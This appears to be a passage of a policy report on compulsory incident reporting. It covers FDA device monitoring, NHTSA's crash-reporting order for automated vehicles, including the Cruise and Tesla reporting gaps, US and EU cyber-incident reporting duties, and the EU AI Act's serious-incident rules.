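Babic and colleagues would therefore add a quarterly report in which manufacturers state whether they have changed the training data or the conditions of use, and whether the model treats similar patients alike. They admit that a manufacturer may not know that the patients its device is used on have changed. An editorial published with Everhart's study calls for active surveillance, in which researchers search routine health records for signs of harm instead of waiting for reports. Active surveillance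 would suit AI well because the same records could show how often a model was right.

The FDA has moved a little in this direction. Its 2025 draft guidance on AI devices says that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" to detect changes in how well a device works, according to *From Bench to Bedside*. Unlike Part 803, the guidance is not binding, and a company could follow it without publishing what it finds. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. The new database should make reports public sooner, but manufacturers will still describe one event at a time.

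## Automated vehicles: the longest-running compulsory reports on AI systems

The FDA's reports often leave it unclear whether AI played any part in an injury. American crash reports on automated vehicles are clearer, because a company has to file one only if software was driving, or helping to drive, around the time of the crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) imposed this requirement in June 2021 through its Standing General Order. IIHS (2026), a research institute funded by insurers, describes the order as the only national crash-reporting requirement for vehicles with driving automation. The order has probably produced the fullest public record of compulsory reports on AI systems. The best-known gaps in that record come from Cruise and Tesla.

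### Which crashes companies must report

The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in Waymo's driverless robotaxis, does all the driving in the places and conditions its makers designed it for. Level 2 driver assistance steers and controls the car's speed, but a human has to watch the road throughout. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2 and so, despite its name, is the Full Self-Driving (FSD) feature that Tesla sells to car owners.

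Only companies that NHTSA names in the order have to report, and there were 106 of them in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about the order's future. Most are carmakers, robotaxi operators or their suppliers. The list also includes comma.ai, which develops the driver-assistance system openpilot. NHTSA began investigating openpilot after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people and injured 11, as reported by Lambert (2026) in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*.

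NHTSA's current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to crashes on public roads if the system was on at any point from 30 seconds before impact until the crash ended. The reporting deadline depends on what happened and on the kind of system in use.

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag going off, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
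| A vehicle towed away | 5 days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Lesser damage, if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

Without the 30-second window, a company could leave out a crash because its system had handed control back to the driver a moment before impact. NHTSA also wants reports of crashes in which the driver may have been confused about who was in control, so the order counts a failed attempt to switch the system on.

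The reporting period starts when the company has "notice" of the crash, which means information from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report even if it has not verified the information or thinks it is wrong, so some first reports are inaccurate.

On the report form, the company gives details of the vehicle, the road, what the vehicle hit, the worst injury, and whether the system was operating in the conditions its makers intended. At the end, it describes in its own words what happened before, during and after the crash. If the company later learns something important about a serious crash, it must send an update by the 15th of the following month. It can be fined up to $27,874 a day for a late, incomplete or untruthful report, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

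### From one day to five

The first version of the order gave companies one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send an update. In April 2023, NHTSA kept the one-day deadline for the worst crashes but allowed five days for less serious ones, according to *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023). The agency also revised the definition of when a system is engaged and clarified what counts as notice.

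NHTSA kept the basic structure of the order, which some observers early in 2025 had expected the new administration to repeal, but eased its obligations, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. It abolished the one-day deadline and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only serious result was a tow. It also stopped requiring most reports of crashes in which another driver hit a robotaxi and caused minor damage. Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report, or to duplicate another company's report on the same crash. NHTSA expects these changes to cut companies' paperwork from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208.

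The 2025 version runs for three years, until April 2028. In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office to renew its permission to collect the reports. Most of the 14 comments it had received, including one from the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2026), supported a three-year extension. NHTSA left the order unchanged and said it planned to make it a permanent regulation. It refused one commenter's request to exempt driver assistance, and refused to require reports of near misses, independent checks on companies' reports, or figures on how far their vehicles drive.

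The decision on near misses leaves a considerable gap. In September 2026 a member of the public petitioned NHTSA to investigate Tesla's robotaxis for allegedly speeding through active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists the petition itself and three social media videos as the evidence. Speeding past a school is dangerous, but the order does not require Tesla to report it unless the car crashes.

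### What companies filed and how NHTSA used it

Before the order, NHTSA learned of crashes like these mainly from the press, owners' complaints and companies that chose to report them. By mid-May 2022, it had received reports on 392 crashes involving driver assistance. In *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, Wiacek (2026) counted 1,493 separate crashes involving automated driving. Espeland (2026) dates these crashes to between July 2021 and June 2025.

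The number of reports is growing. NHTSA now expects about 3,704 crash reports a year on driver assistance, which it says is consistent with what companies have been sending. It also expects 5,425 a year on automated driving, more than three times the number of crashes in Wiacek's count for the first four years. It expects about half of those to involve crashes serious enough for the five-day deadline.

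Some reports have led to investigations. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining FSD after Tesla reported four crashes in poor visibility, such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. In May 2025 Waymo recalled 1,212 robotaxis through a software update after NHTSA investigated low-speed collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. NHTSA had learned of some of these collisions from Waymo's reports and of others from public sources.

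The reports help less with behaviour that seldom ends in a crash. NHTSA is also investigating whether FSD breaks traffic laws, in a case covering about 2.88 million Teslas. By December 2025 it had documented 80 violations, according to Electrek (2026), a news site about electric vehicles. Drivers' complaints accounted for 62, Tesla's reports for 14 and media accounts for four. If a car runs a red light at an empty junction, Tesla has no crash to report, but the driver can still complain to NHTSA.

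### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it. She survived with serious injuries.

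More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials the next day, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. Cruise's representatives did not mention it at those meetings. They planned to play the full video and let officials notice the dragging themselves, but in some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written report it sent to NHTSA that day and the update due ten days after the crash.

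The dragging came to light through California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The DMV said the video it saw on October 3 had ended when the taxi first stopped. It heard about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the rest of the recording and received it on October 13. Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the whole video at the first meeting. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

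The fines came later and were modest:

- California's utilities regulator, which licenses taxi services, imposed a penalty of $112,500 in June 2024.
- NHTSA settled for $1.5 million in September 2024. Cruise also had to submit a plan for improving its reports, and to tell NHTSA how many vehicles it was running and how far they drove.
- Federal prosecutors obtained a $500,000 criminal fine in November 2024. Cruise admitted that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and the prosecutors agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company complied with their terms.

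Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. It took all its driverless cars off the road within days and recalled 950 vehicles to correct their software. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

The short deadline does not explain Cruise's omission, since its staff had the video within hours. The dragging belonged in the narrative, the part of the form where a company has the most freedom to decide what to include. NHTSA says it checks reports against police records, press coverage and complaints. These checks can find unreported crashes but are less likely to show what a car did in the seconds after impact if only the company has the recording.

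### What Tesla withholds

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. It removes personal details, and companies may ask it to keep three other items confidential: the version of the driving system, whether the system was operating in its intended conditions, and the narrative of the crash. NHTSA ruled out confidentiality for the rest of the form because police reports and public crash databases already contain that kind of information.

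Tesla has used this exception heavily. In one recent case, a Tesla crossed the median of a New Jersey highway and killed Phillip Eastman, a school board member. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes how Tesla reported that driver assistance was engaged but withheld the details. A month later, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found further deaths in NHTSA's redacted records. Both headlines name two systems because readers cannot tell which one was in use when Tesla withholds the version. Autopilot mostly follows lanes on main roads, while FSD also handles city streets.

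Tesla has a commercial reason for secrecy. When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for withheld crash data, Tesla told the court in 2025 that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked. That is probably true, but Tesla owners would also want that information when deciding whether to trust the latest update.

NHTSA sees the complete report, so the redactions do not stop it from investigating. But it may not give confidential business information to state governments, so a state that licenses robotaxis has to get the narrative from the company or do without it. According to NHTSA's guide to the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, information covered by a company's properly filed confidentiality request stays confidential until the agency's chief counsel rules on the request.

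### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Tesla was reporting crashes on time. The opening notice (NHTSA, 2025) describes numerous reports that Tesla submitted several months or more after the crashes, many of them in a single batch. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

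The reporting deadline runs from the day the company learns of a crash, so a report on an old crash may still be on time. Tesla might not have learned of a crash for months if the car failed to transmit its data. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter dated September 25, NHTSA listed about 120 reports and asked when Tesla had first learned of each crash. It also asked for a history of system failures since 2021 and details of a suspected fault in a communication module in the cars.

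In the letter, NHTSA also raised a more serious possibility, saying it had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes that the company never reported. A data failure would not excuse this, since a customer's complaint counts as notice. In a revised letter two weeks later, NHTSA cited an article in *The Independent* and asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people. It also asked whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for crashes it had missed.

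Tesla had until November 21, 2025, to reply. The inquiry was still open in January 2026, when Tesla asked for more time to answer questions about FSD and traffic laws and cited the inquiry as one of several parallel investigations. The company said it had 8,313 records left to review by hand and could manage about 300 a day. NHTSA gave it five more weeks. NHTSA had not announced a penalty for late reporting by then, but under the 2025 version of the order it can still punish breaches of the earlier deadlines.

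### Why companies with better data report more

Tesla dominates the crash figures. By August 2025 it had reported more than 2,300 crashes, including 40 of the 43 fatal ones in the data, according to *Tesla autopilot fsd crash report delay nhtsa*, an unofficial copy of an article in The Verge. Those numbers may reflect how dangerous Tesla's cars are, but they also reflect how much the company knows about them.

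NHTSA warns that a manufacturer with advanced data recording may report more crashes than a rival that relies on customers for information. Many Teslas send data to the company after a serious crash, including whether driver assistance was on. A carmaker without such a connection may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch, and the owner may not mention that the system was on. Without other evidence that it was on, the carmaker has nothing to report. Robotaxi operators have the most complete information because they own or manage the vehicles, fit them with many cameras and sensors, and monitor them remotely.

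Even Tesla's data have large gaps. When NHTSA closed an investigation into Autopilot in April 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an air bag or similar safety device had deployed. Air bags deploy in only about 18% of the crashes that American police record. A damaged antenna or poor mobile coverage could also prevent the car from sending data.

The order requires companies to report what they learn about crashes, including any new information they receive after a first report, but not to seek out information. A manufacturer that improves its monitoring will therefore have more crashes to report and may look worse in the press, while one whose cars have no data connection can comply fully and report very little. Requiring every company to record and transmit the same basic crash data would reduce this bias, but NHTSA has left such design requirements out of the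 order because it considers them beyond the scope of incident reporting.

### Why raw counts rank fleets wrongly

Suppose that two robotaxi companies report their crashes fully and honestly. The figures below are invented.

| | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes | 40 | 15 |
| Miles driven | 10 million | 1 million |
| Crashes per million miles | 4 | 15 |

Fleet B crashes nearly four times as often per mile as Fleet A. Fleet A has more than twice as many crashes in total because it drove ten times as far, so a newspaper that ranked companies by their number of reports would wrongly call it the more dangerous.

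Poor monitoring can widen the error. If Fleet B's operator detected only half its crashes, the true total would be 30, or 30 per million miles. Adjusting for mileage also doesn't account for where a fleet drives, and a million miles on quiet suburban roads is easier than a million miles in central San Francisco.

NHTSA does not collect mileage under the order. When it published the first data in 2022, its administrator, Steven Cliff, warned against drawing conclusions from them alone. WHDH, a Boston television station, pointed out that two of the technologies with the most reported crashes were also among the most widely used. Tesla fitted Autopilot to every car it made, and Waymo ran the country's largest robotaxi service. Until 2025, a car's manufacturer, software developer and operator might each report the same crash, so NHTSA said that the total number of reports was "not a meaningful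 safety metric".

In 2026 NHTSA defended leaving mileage out, describing the order as an early-warning system for finding defects and saying it could ask for mileage once it opened an investigation. That is reasonable for the agency, since four similar crashes in fog are worth investigating however far the fleet has driven. But crash counts without mileage don't help a city council decide whether to welcome a robotaxi company, or a buyer compare two cars. Waymo publishes the mileage of its driverless cars, so outsiders can estimate its crash rate, which they can't do for a company that publishes only the number of its crashes.

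## Cybersecurity: short deadlines, protected reports and overlapping duties

A company that reports a cyberattack is usually the victim of a crime, whereas a carmaker that reports a crash may be describing a fault in its own product. The attacker may still be inside the company's network, so legislators have set short reporting deadlines to let authorities warn other potential targets. In the United States, they have also promised victims more legal protection than carmakers or device manufacturers get. AI companies are targets too, as in the 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

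### Three duties compared

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022 for organisations that run essential services, such as power and water. The EU's NIS2 directive, adopted that December, covers sectors from energy and banking to food and cloud computing. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, adopted a cyber incident disclosure rule for listed companies.

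| | CIRCIA | NIS2 | Securities rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A substantial cyber incident, or any ransom payment after a ransomware attack | An incident that has caused, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | An incident that the company judges material, meaning important to investors |
| Deadline | 72 hours for an incident, 24 hours for a payment | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, a month more for the final report | Four business days |
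| Recipient | CISA | The national authority or its emergency response team | The SEC and the public |
| Publicity | Confidential | Usually confidential, but the authority may inform the public | Public at once |

The deadlines start at different points. Under the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents*, the 72 hours start when the company "reasonably believes" that a reportable incident has happened. The NIS2 deadlines start when the company becomes aware of a significant incident. The SEC's four days start only when the company decides that the incident is material. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, but it still has some control over when the deadline starts.

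Suppose a cloud company listed in New York, with European customers, finds ransomware on its servers at 9 a.m. on a Monday and sees at once that the attack is serious. It must send a European authority a warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. If CIRCIA's rules are in force and cover the company, it must also report the attack to CISA by 9 a.m. on Thursday, and if it pays the ransom at noon on Wednesday, it must report the payment by noon on Thursday. If it decides the following Monday that the attack is material, it must tell the public by that Friday.

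NIS2 covers more near misses than CIRCIA. An intrusion that could have shut down a hospital is reportable under NIS2 even if the hospital stayed open, whereas CIRCIA requires a report only if there was actual loss, disruption or unauthorised access. NIS2 also lets organisations report other near misses voluntarily, and doing so cannot create new obligations for them.

The SEC wrote its rule for investors, so other companies' engineers learn little from the filings. A company that reports an attack must describe its nature, scope and timing and its likely effect on the business, but may leave out technical details that would hinder the company's response. The Attorney General can allow a delay to protect national security or public safety. Attackers can also use the disclosure requirement to put pressure on victims. In November 2023, a month before the rule took effect, a ransomware gang said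 it had complained to the SEC that its victim, the software company MeridianLink, had not disclosed the attack.

### A warning first, the explanation later

Staff at a power company who find their files encrypted and a ransom note on their screens know at once that they have been attacked, but they may need weeks to find out how the attackers got in, what they copied and whether they have left. In the meantime, the attackers could use the same method elsewhere. However, a regulator that demanded a full account within a day would tie up the people who should be restoring the power.

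NIS2 solves this by dividing the report into stages. EUR-Lex (2022), the EU's online law library, sets out what each must contain:

- **Within 24 hours:** an early warning, which indicates whether the company suspects a malicious act and whether other countries could be affected.
- **Within 72 hours:** a first assessment of severity and impact, with any "indicators of compromise". These are technical traces, such as an address the attackers used, that other organisations can look for in their own networks.
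- **Within a month of the second report:** a detailed description, the likely cause and the countermeasures. If the attack is still going on, the company sends a progress report and has a month after dealing with the attack to finish.

According to the directive's preamble, legislators wanted both swift warnings to limit the spread of an attack and detailed reports to learn from. Under the preamble, governments should also make sure that reporting does not take staff away from handling the incident. Where possible, the authority must reply to the early warning within 24 hours with initial feedback and, if the company asks, advice, so reporting early can bring help while the attack is still under way.

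CIRCIA's process is simpler: the company sends one report within 72 hours, then promptly adds any substantial new information until it tells CISA that the incident is over. Congress barred CISA from requiring the first report any sooner. The EU has since also used staged deadlines for serious incidents involving AI models.

### What protection CIRCIA gives a report

Lawyers for a hacked company often worry that an honest report will become the first exhibit in a lawsuit. Congress answered with several protections, set out in the U.S. Code:

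- Nobody can obtain the report through federal or state public-records laws.
- Nobody can sue the company for having submitted it.
- No court or regulator can receive the report in evidence, and the other side in a lawsuit cannot demand it. The same goes for drafts and notes written solely to prepare it.
- Submitting the report does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection.
- Federal, state and local governments may not use information they obtained only from the report to take action against the company.

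These protections cover only the report itself, so a customer whose data the attackers stole can still sue and demand the server logs and emails that the company would have had anyway. Prosecutors may use the report to pursue the attackers. CISA must immediately check each report for signs of a continuing threat and quickly share useful warnings without naming the victim.

As an exception to the ban on regulatory use, a regulator that lets companies meet its own reporting rule by filing with CISA may use what they file. A company that files one report instead of three may therefore have to give up some of its protection.

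NIS2 gives reporting companies much less protection. The directive provides that the "mere act of notification" must not increase a company's liability, but it has no general ban on using a notification's contents against the company.

### If a company stays silent

If CISA has reason to believe, from press coverage for example, that a company has failed to report an incident, it can first ask the company for information. The company's answer gets the same protection as a report filed on time. If CISA doesn't get an adequate answer within 72 hours, its director can issue a subpoena. If the company ignores the subpoena, the Attorney General can take it to court, and a judge can punish it for contempt, according to the U.S. Code.

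Waiting for the subpoena is risky because CISA may give what it obtains that way to a regulator or prosecutor, who can use it against the company. But the reporting provisions set no fine for missing the deadline, whereas NHTSA can impose daily fines on carmakers. CISA also needs some reason to ask, so it may never contact a company that quietly pays a ransom if the criminals keep their word.

### Still waiting for the American rule

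CIRCIA's reporting duties do not apply yet, because Congress left the details to a CISA regulation. CISA's April 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations. Many commenters asked for a narrower scope and a lighter burden, and CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version.

CISA then planned public meetings for March and April 2026 but called them off because the department's funding lapsed (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). It held them in June and, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026), aimed to finish the rule by September. It sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1. The review was still pending on November 10, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The law firm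 Wiley noted in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that the text was not public, so outsiders could not tell how far CISA had narrowed its proposal.

In the meantime, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, though other organisations can do so voluntarily. On November 9 CISA introduced a more detailed form, which uses a standard vocabulary, MITRE ATT&CK, for attackers' methods. The agency hopes this will help it recognise when separately reported attacks belong to one campaign.

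### Fifty-two federal duties

Companies' main complaint about CIRCIA is that it adds to the many existing reporting requirements. In September 2023 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CISA's parent department, counted 52 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, either in force or proposed, according to Wiley's *DHS Calls for Critical Harmonization of Cyber Incident Reporting* (2023). Of these, 45 were already in force across 22 agencies, according to IT Brew's *Cyber incident reporting requirements are way too complex federal report finds* (2023). DHS recommended a standard definition of a reportable incident and a common form.

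Congress anticipated the problem when it wrote CIRCIA, which requires any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. The law also excuses a company from reporting to CISA if the company must already give another agency substantially similar information in a similar time. This exemption applies only if CISA and the other agency have signed an agreement and set up a way to share reports. To coordinate the agencies, Congress created the council that produced the count of 52, but it gave the council no new power over their rules. The SEC, for example, can keep its own trigger and deadline whatever the council recommends.

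Progress since then has been mostly procedural. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* that DHS had met all 13 of CIRCIA's requirements due by March 2024, including publishing the proposed rule. But in autumn 2026 a GAO panel still heard that a single incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own definition and deadline, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Upcoming rules will also give federal contractors 72 hours to report a breach, according to Starks (2026) in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told Federal News Network that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting CISA's final rule to existing requirements.

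The European Commission has proposed a more direct remedy, a single online entry point run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. A company would file there once, and the portal would forward the report to every authority entitled to it. The portal would take reports required under NIS2, the EU's data protection law and several other laws, using harmonised templates, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* notes that NIS2's reporting triggers, contents and deadlines would not change, so companies would do less paperwork but would still have to work out which laws apply.

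Slaughter and May's *EU proposes single entry point for cyber incident reporting* relays concerns that ENISA would be storing many sensitive reports in one place and that the portal could become a "single point of failure". CENTR, which represents Europe's national domain registries, supports a single entry point in principle but objects to running it at EU level. It argues that this mainly helps a limited number of companies, normally based outside the EU, and could weaken operators' relationships with their national authorities. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) calls for the portal to take AI Act reports as well. National governments agreed their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but the portal is not yet law.

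### The Cyber Safety Review Board

Short incident reports can together reveal a campaign of attacks, but they seldom explain why one important attack succeeded. To find out why such attacks succeed, DHS set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, under an executive order that President Biden had signed the previous year. The board was modeled on the NTSB, which investigates air crashes, and brought together officials and security experts from private companies. It published three reports. It had no power to compel evidence, so it depended on companies' cooperation.

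The board's 2024 report on Microsoft shows what such an investigation can add. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft said publicly that September that the key had probably leaked through a crash record. The board questioned the company repeatedly and learned that Microsoft had no evidence for this. Microsoft corrected its account in March 2024, and the board reported that the company still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. A one-month deadline would not have helped, and an authority that simply filed Microsoft's explanation would have recorded an unproven cause.

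The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The board could not fine Microsoft, but the company told Congress that it accepted responsibility for every issue in the report. Microsoft also tied part of its executives' pay to security.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of all DHS advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board, citing misuse of resources. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. DHS could dismiss the board's members with a memo because the board sat inside the department and rested on an executive order, unlike the NTSB, which Congress created by statute and made independent.

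### Does reporting improve security?

The best evidence comes from older laws on stolen personal data. Kesari found that reports to state attorneys general cut identity theft complaints by about a tenth. That result is encouraging, but it concerns consumers, so it is weak evidence of whether a report from one power company protects another.

There is almost no direct evidence for that. CIRCIA has produced no compulsory reports to study. NIS2 has applied only since October 2024, and the European Commission's first review of it is not due until October 2027. GAO's statement that DHS "should be better positioned" to help organisations defend themselves is a forecast. Counting reports will not answer the question either, because better detection raises the number just as more attacks do.

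The review board encountered this lack of data in its first investigation, which concerned a flaw in Log4j, free software built into products worldwide. The board concluded in 2022 that attackers had exploited the flaw less than many experts had feared. It admitted that this was hard to establish, because many organisations did not collect the information and reporting was still largely voluntary. Compulsory reports to CISA should make such questions easier to answer, at least for critical infrastructure.

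## The European Union's duty to report serious AI incidents

In July 2025 the European Union and China were the only jurisdictions that required incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim. The EU's rules are in its AI Act, a 2024 law whose provisions take effect in stages. The Act contains one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Both duties use the same definition of a serious incident, but so far only the one on general-purpose models has had any practical effect.

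### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is any incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" has one of four results:

- someone dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- the running of critical infrastructure suffers a "serious and irreversible disruption"
- someone breaches an EU-law obligation meant to protect fundamental rights
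- property or the environment suffers serious harm

An incident counts as serious only if harm has happened, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that this definition leaves out near misses. If an AI system at a waterworks orders a dangerous dose of chlorine and an engineer cancels the order in time, the system's provider does not have to report it.

The European Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour as possible incidents or malfunctions, according to a law firm's summary, Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*. This is broader than the FDA's approach to medical devices, which does not cover a gradual decline in accuracy. Under the EU rules, though, no one has to report a decline unless it causes one of the listed harms.

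The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" covers harm that occurs through a human decision. Standard Intelligence's *Serious incident reporting*, a vendor's guide to the Act, gives the example of a doctor who harms a patient by acting on software's incorrect analysis of the case. The Act sets no limit on how long the chain of causes can be. If a chatbot explains how to disable a smoke alarm and a house later burns down, the chatbot's developer has to judge whether it contributed enough for the fire to be reportable.

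In the definition, "serious" applies to harm to health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not to breaches of fundamental rights, so read literally it covers a hiring system that rejects even one applicant because of her ethnicity. Standard Intelligence assumes a higher threshold, discrimination "across a significant number of applicants", but those words are not in the definition. Under the draft guidance, whether property damage is serious depends on how significant the property was and whether the damage is permanent, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). For environmental harm, the guidance relies on existing EU directives.

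The word "irreversible" is the most problematic part of the definition. A disruption of critical infrastructure has to be both serious and irreversible, but engineers can nearly always restore power or water. If an AI system blacked out a city for a day, the disruption would be serious but reversible, so on a literal reading the provider would not have to report it as a disruption, though it would have to report any death the blackout caused. The OECD's otherwise similar definition requires only a disruption. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity is wider still, since it also covers some near misses.

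### Industry's objections and the Commission's answer

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, reports broad industry criticism of these terms, many of which the Act defines vaguely or not at all. Companies have to write procedures that tell staff when to raise the alarm, and they cannot do that without knowing what triggers the duty to report. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, written before the Act was final, questions how anyone could judge seriousness uniformly, given that the whole procedure depends on that first judgement.

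The Commission responded with guidance and did not change the definition. It published a draft and a reporting template on September 26, 2025, nearly two months after the deadline in the Act. It promised clearer definitions, practical examples and an explanation of how the duty fits with other reporting laws (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025), and invited companies to send in their own examples. The consultation closed on November 7, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2, 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, 2025). The Commission does not appear to have published a final version by early December 2026.

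Guidance can settle many questions, such as which injuries count as serious. But it can't remove the word "irreversible" from the Act, and a court may interpret the definition differently.

### Article 73: high-risk systems

An AI system can be high-risk because of how it is used or because it is a safety component of a product. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, gives examples such as sorting CVs, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and assisting in robotic surgery.

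Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. This regulator checks whether products on sale comply with the law. The article sets three deadlines for reporting (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 73*).

| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| A widespread infringement, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after learning of it |
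| A death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

The AI Act's three reporting periods are maximums, and they match those for medical device manufacturers in the EU. A provider must report immediately once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. After a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. As under NIS2, it may send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

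The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later study of the causes. Airlines have a similar duty to preserve wreckage, and the need is at least as great for AI, because retraining a faulty model may destroy the best evidence of what went wrong. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report, and it must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident.

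Article 73 leaves many accidents to other laws. Providers of AI systems that are medical devices, or safety components of them, report injuries under the medical device rules and use Article 73 only to report breaches of fundamental rights. Cars, aircraft and trains remain almost entirely under their own safety laws, so Article 73 would not cover a robotaxi crash in Europe. Article 73 therefore mainly adds information about discrimination and other breaches of rights, which regulators of physical products seldom collect.

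### Working through an example

Suppose a software company starts selling a CV-screening system in France in January 2028. On March 1, staff at a retailer that uses it notice that for months it has rejected nearly every applicant with a North African name.

The system is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists software that filters job applications. It has misclassified people, which the draft guidance treats as a possible malfunction. EU law forbids racial discrimination in hiring, so the result breaches an obligation that protects fundamental rights. The retailer's recruiters made the final decisions, but indirect causes also count.

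The ordinary 15-day limit applies, so the report is due by March 16. The company may have less time than it expects, because under Article 73 the period can start when the deployer, here the retailer, learns of the incident. If the software was also rejecting the same group in Germany and Spain, the company would probably face the two-day limit for a widespread infringement, which is roughly unlawful harm to people in at least three EU countries. It would then have to report by March 3.

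The report goes to the French market surveillance authority, which must inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. If the company had built the software on its own general-purpose model, it would instead report to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. The AI Office would pass the information to the authority in the company's home country. The 2026 amendments to the Act made the AI Office responsible for most systems built this way.

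None of this happens unless someone notices the pattern. A rejected applicant sees one rejection and a doctor sees one wrong diagnosis, and they cannot tell how the software treated everyone else. Only the retailer or the software company, neither of which will welcome the findings, can compare the results.

### What the 2026 amendments did to Article 73

The example is set in 2028 because companies selling hiring software are not yet required to report incidents under Article 73. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier. It postponed the rules to December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The preamble to the European Parliament and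 Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

The Omnibus did not postpone Article 73, which has formally applied since August 2, 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify a system as high-risk are among those postponed. Under Article 111, a high-risk system that is on the market before the postponed rules start also comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. So nobody appears to owe a report under Article 73 before December 2027.

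Under Article 111, a company that puts its hiring software on sale before December 2027 and never substantially redesigns it may never have to report an incident. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception, and their providers and deployers must comply by August 2030. Most AI products change often, so many will come under the Act, but a provider that wants to avoid the duty has a reason to keep its changes small.

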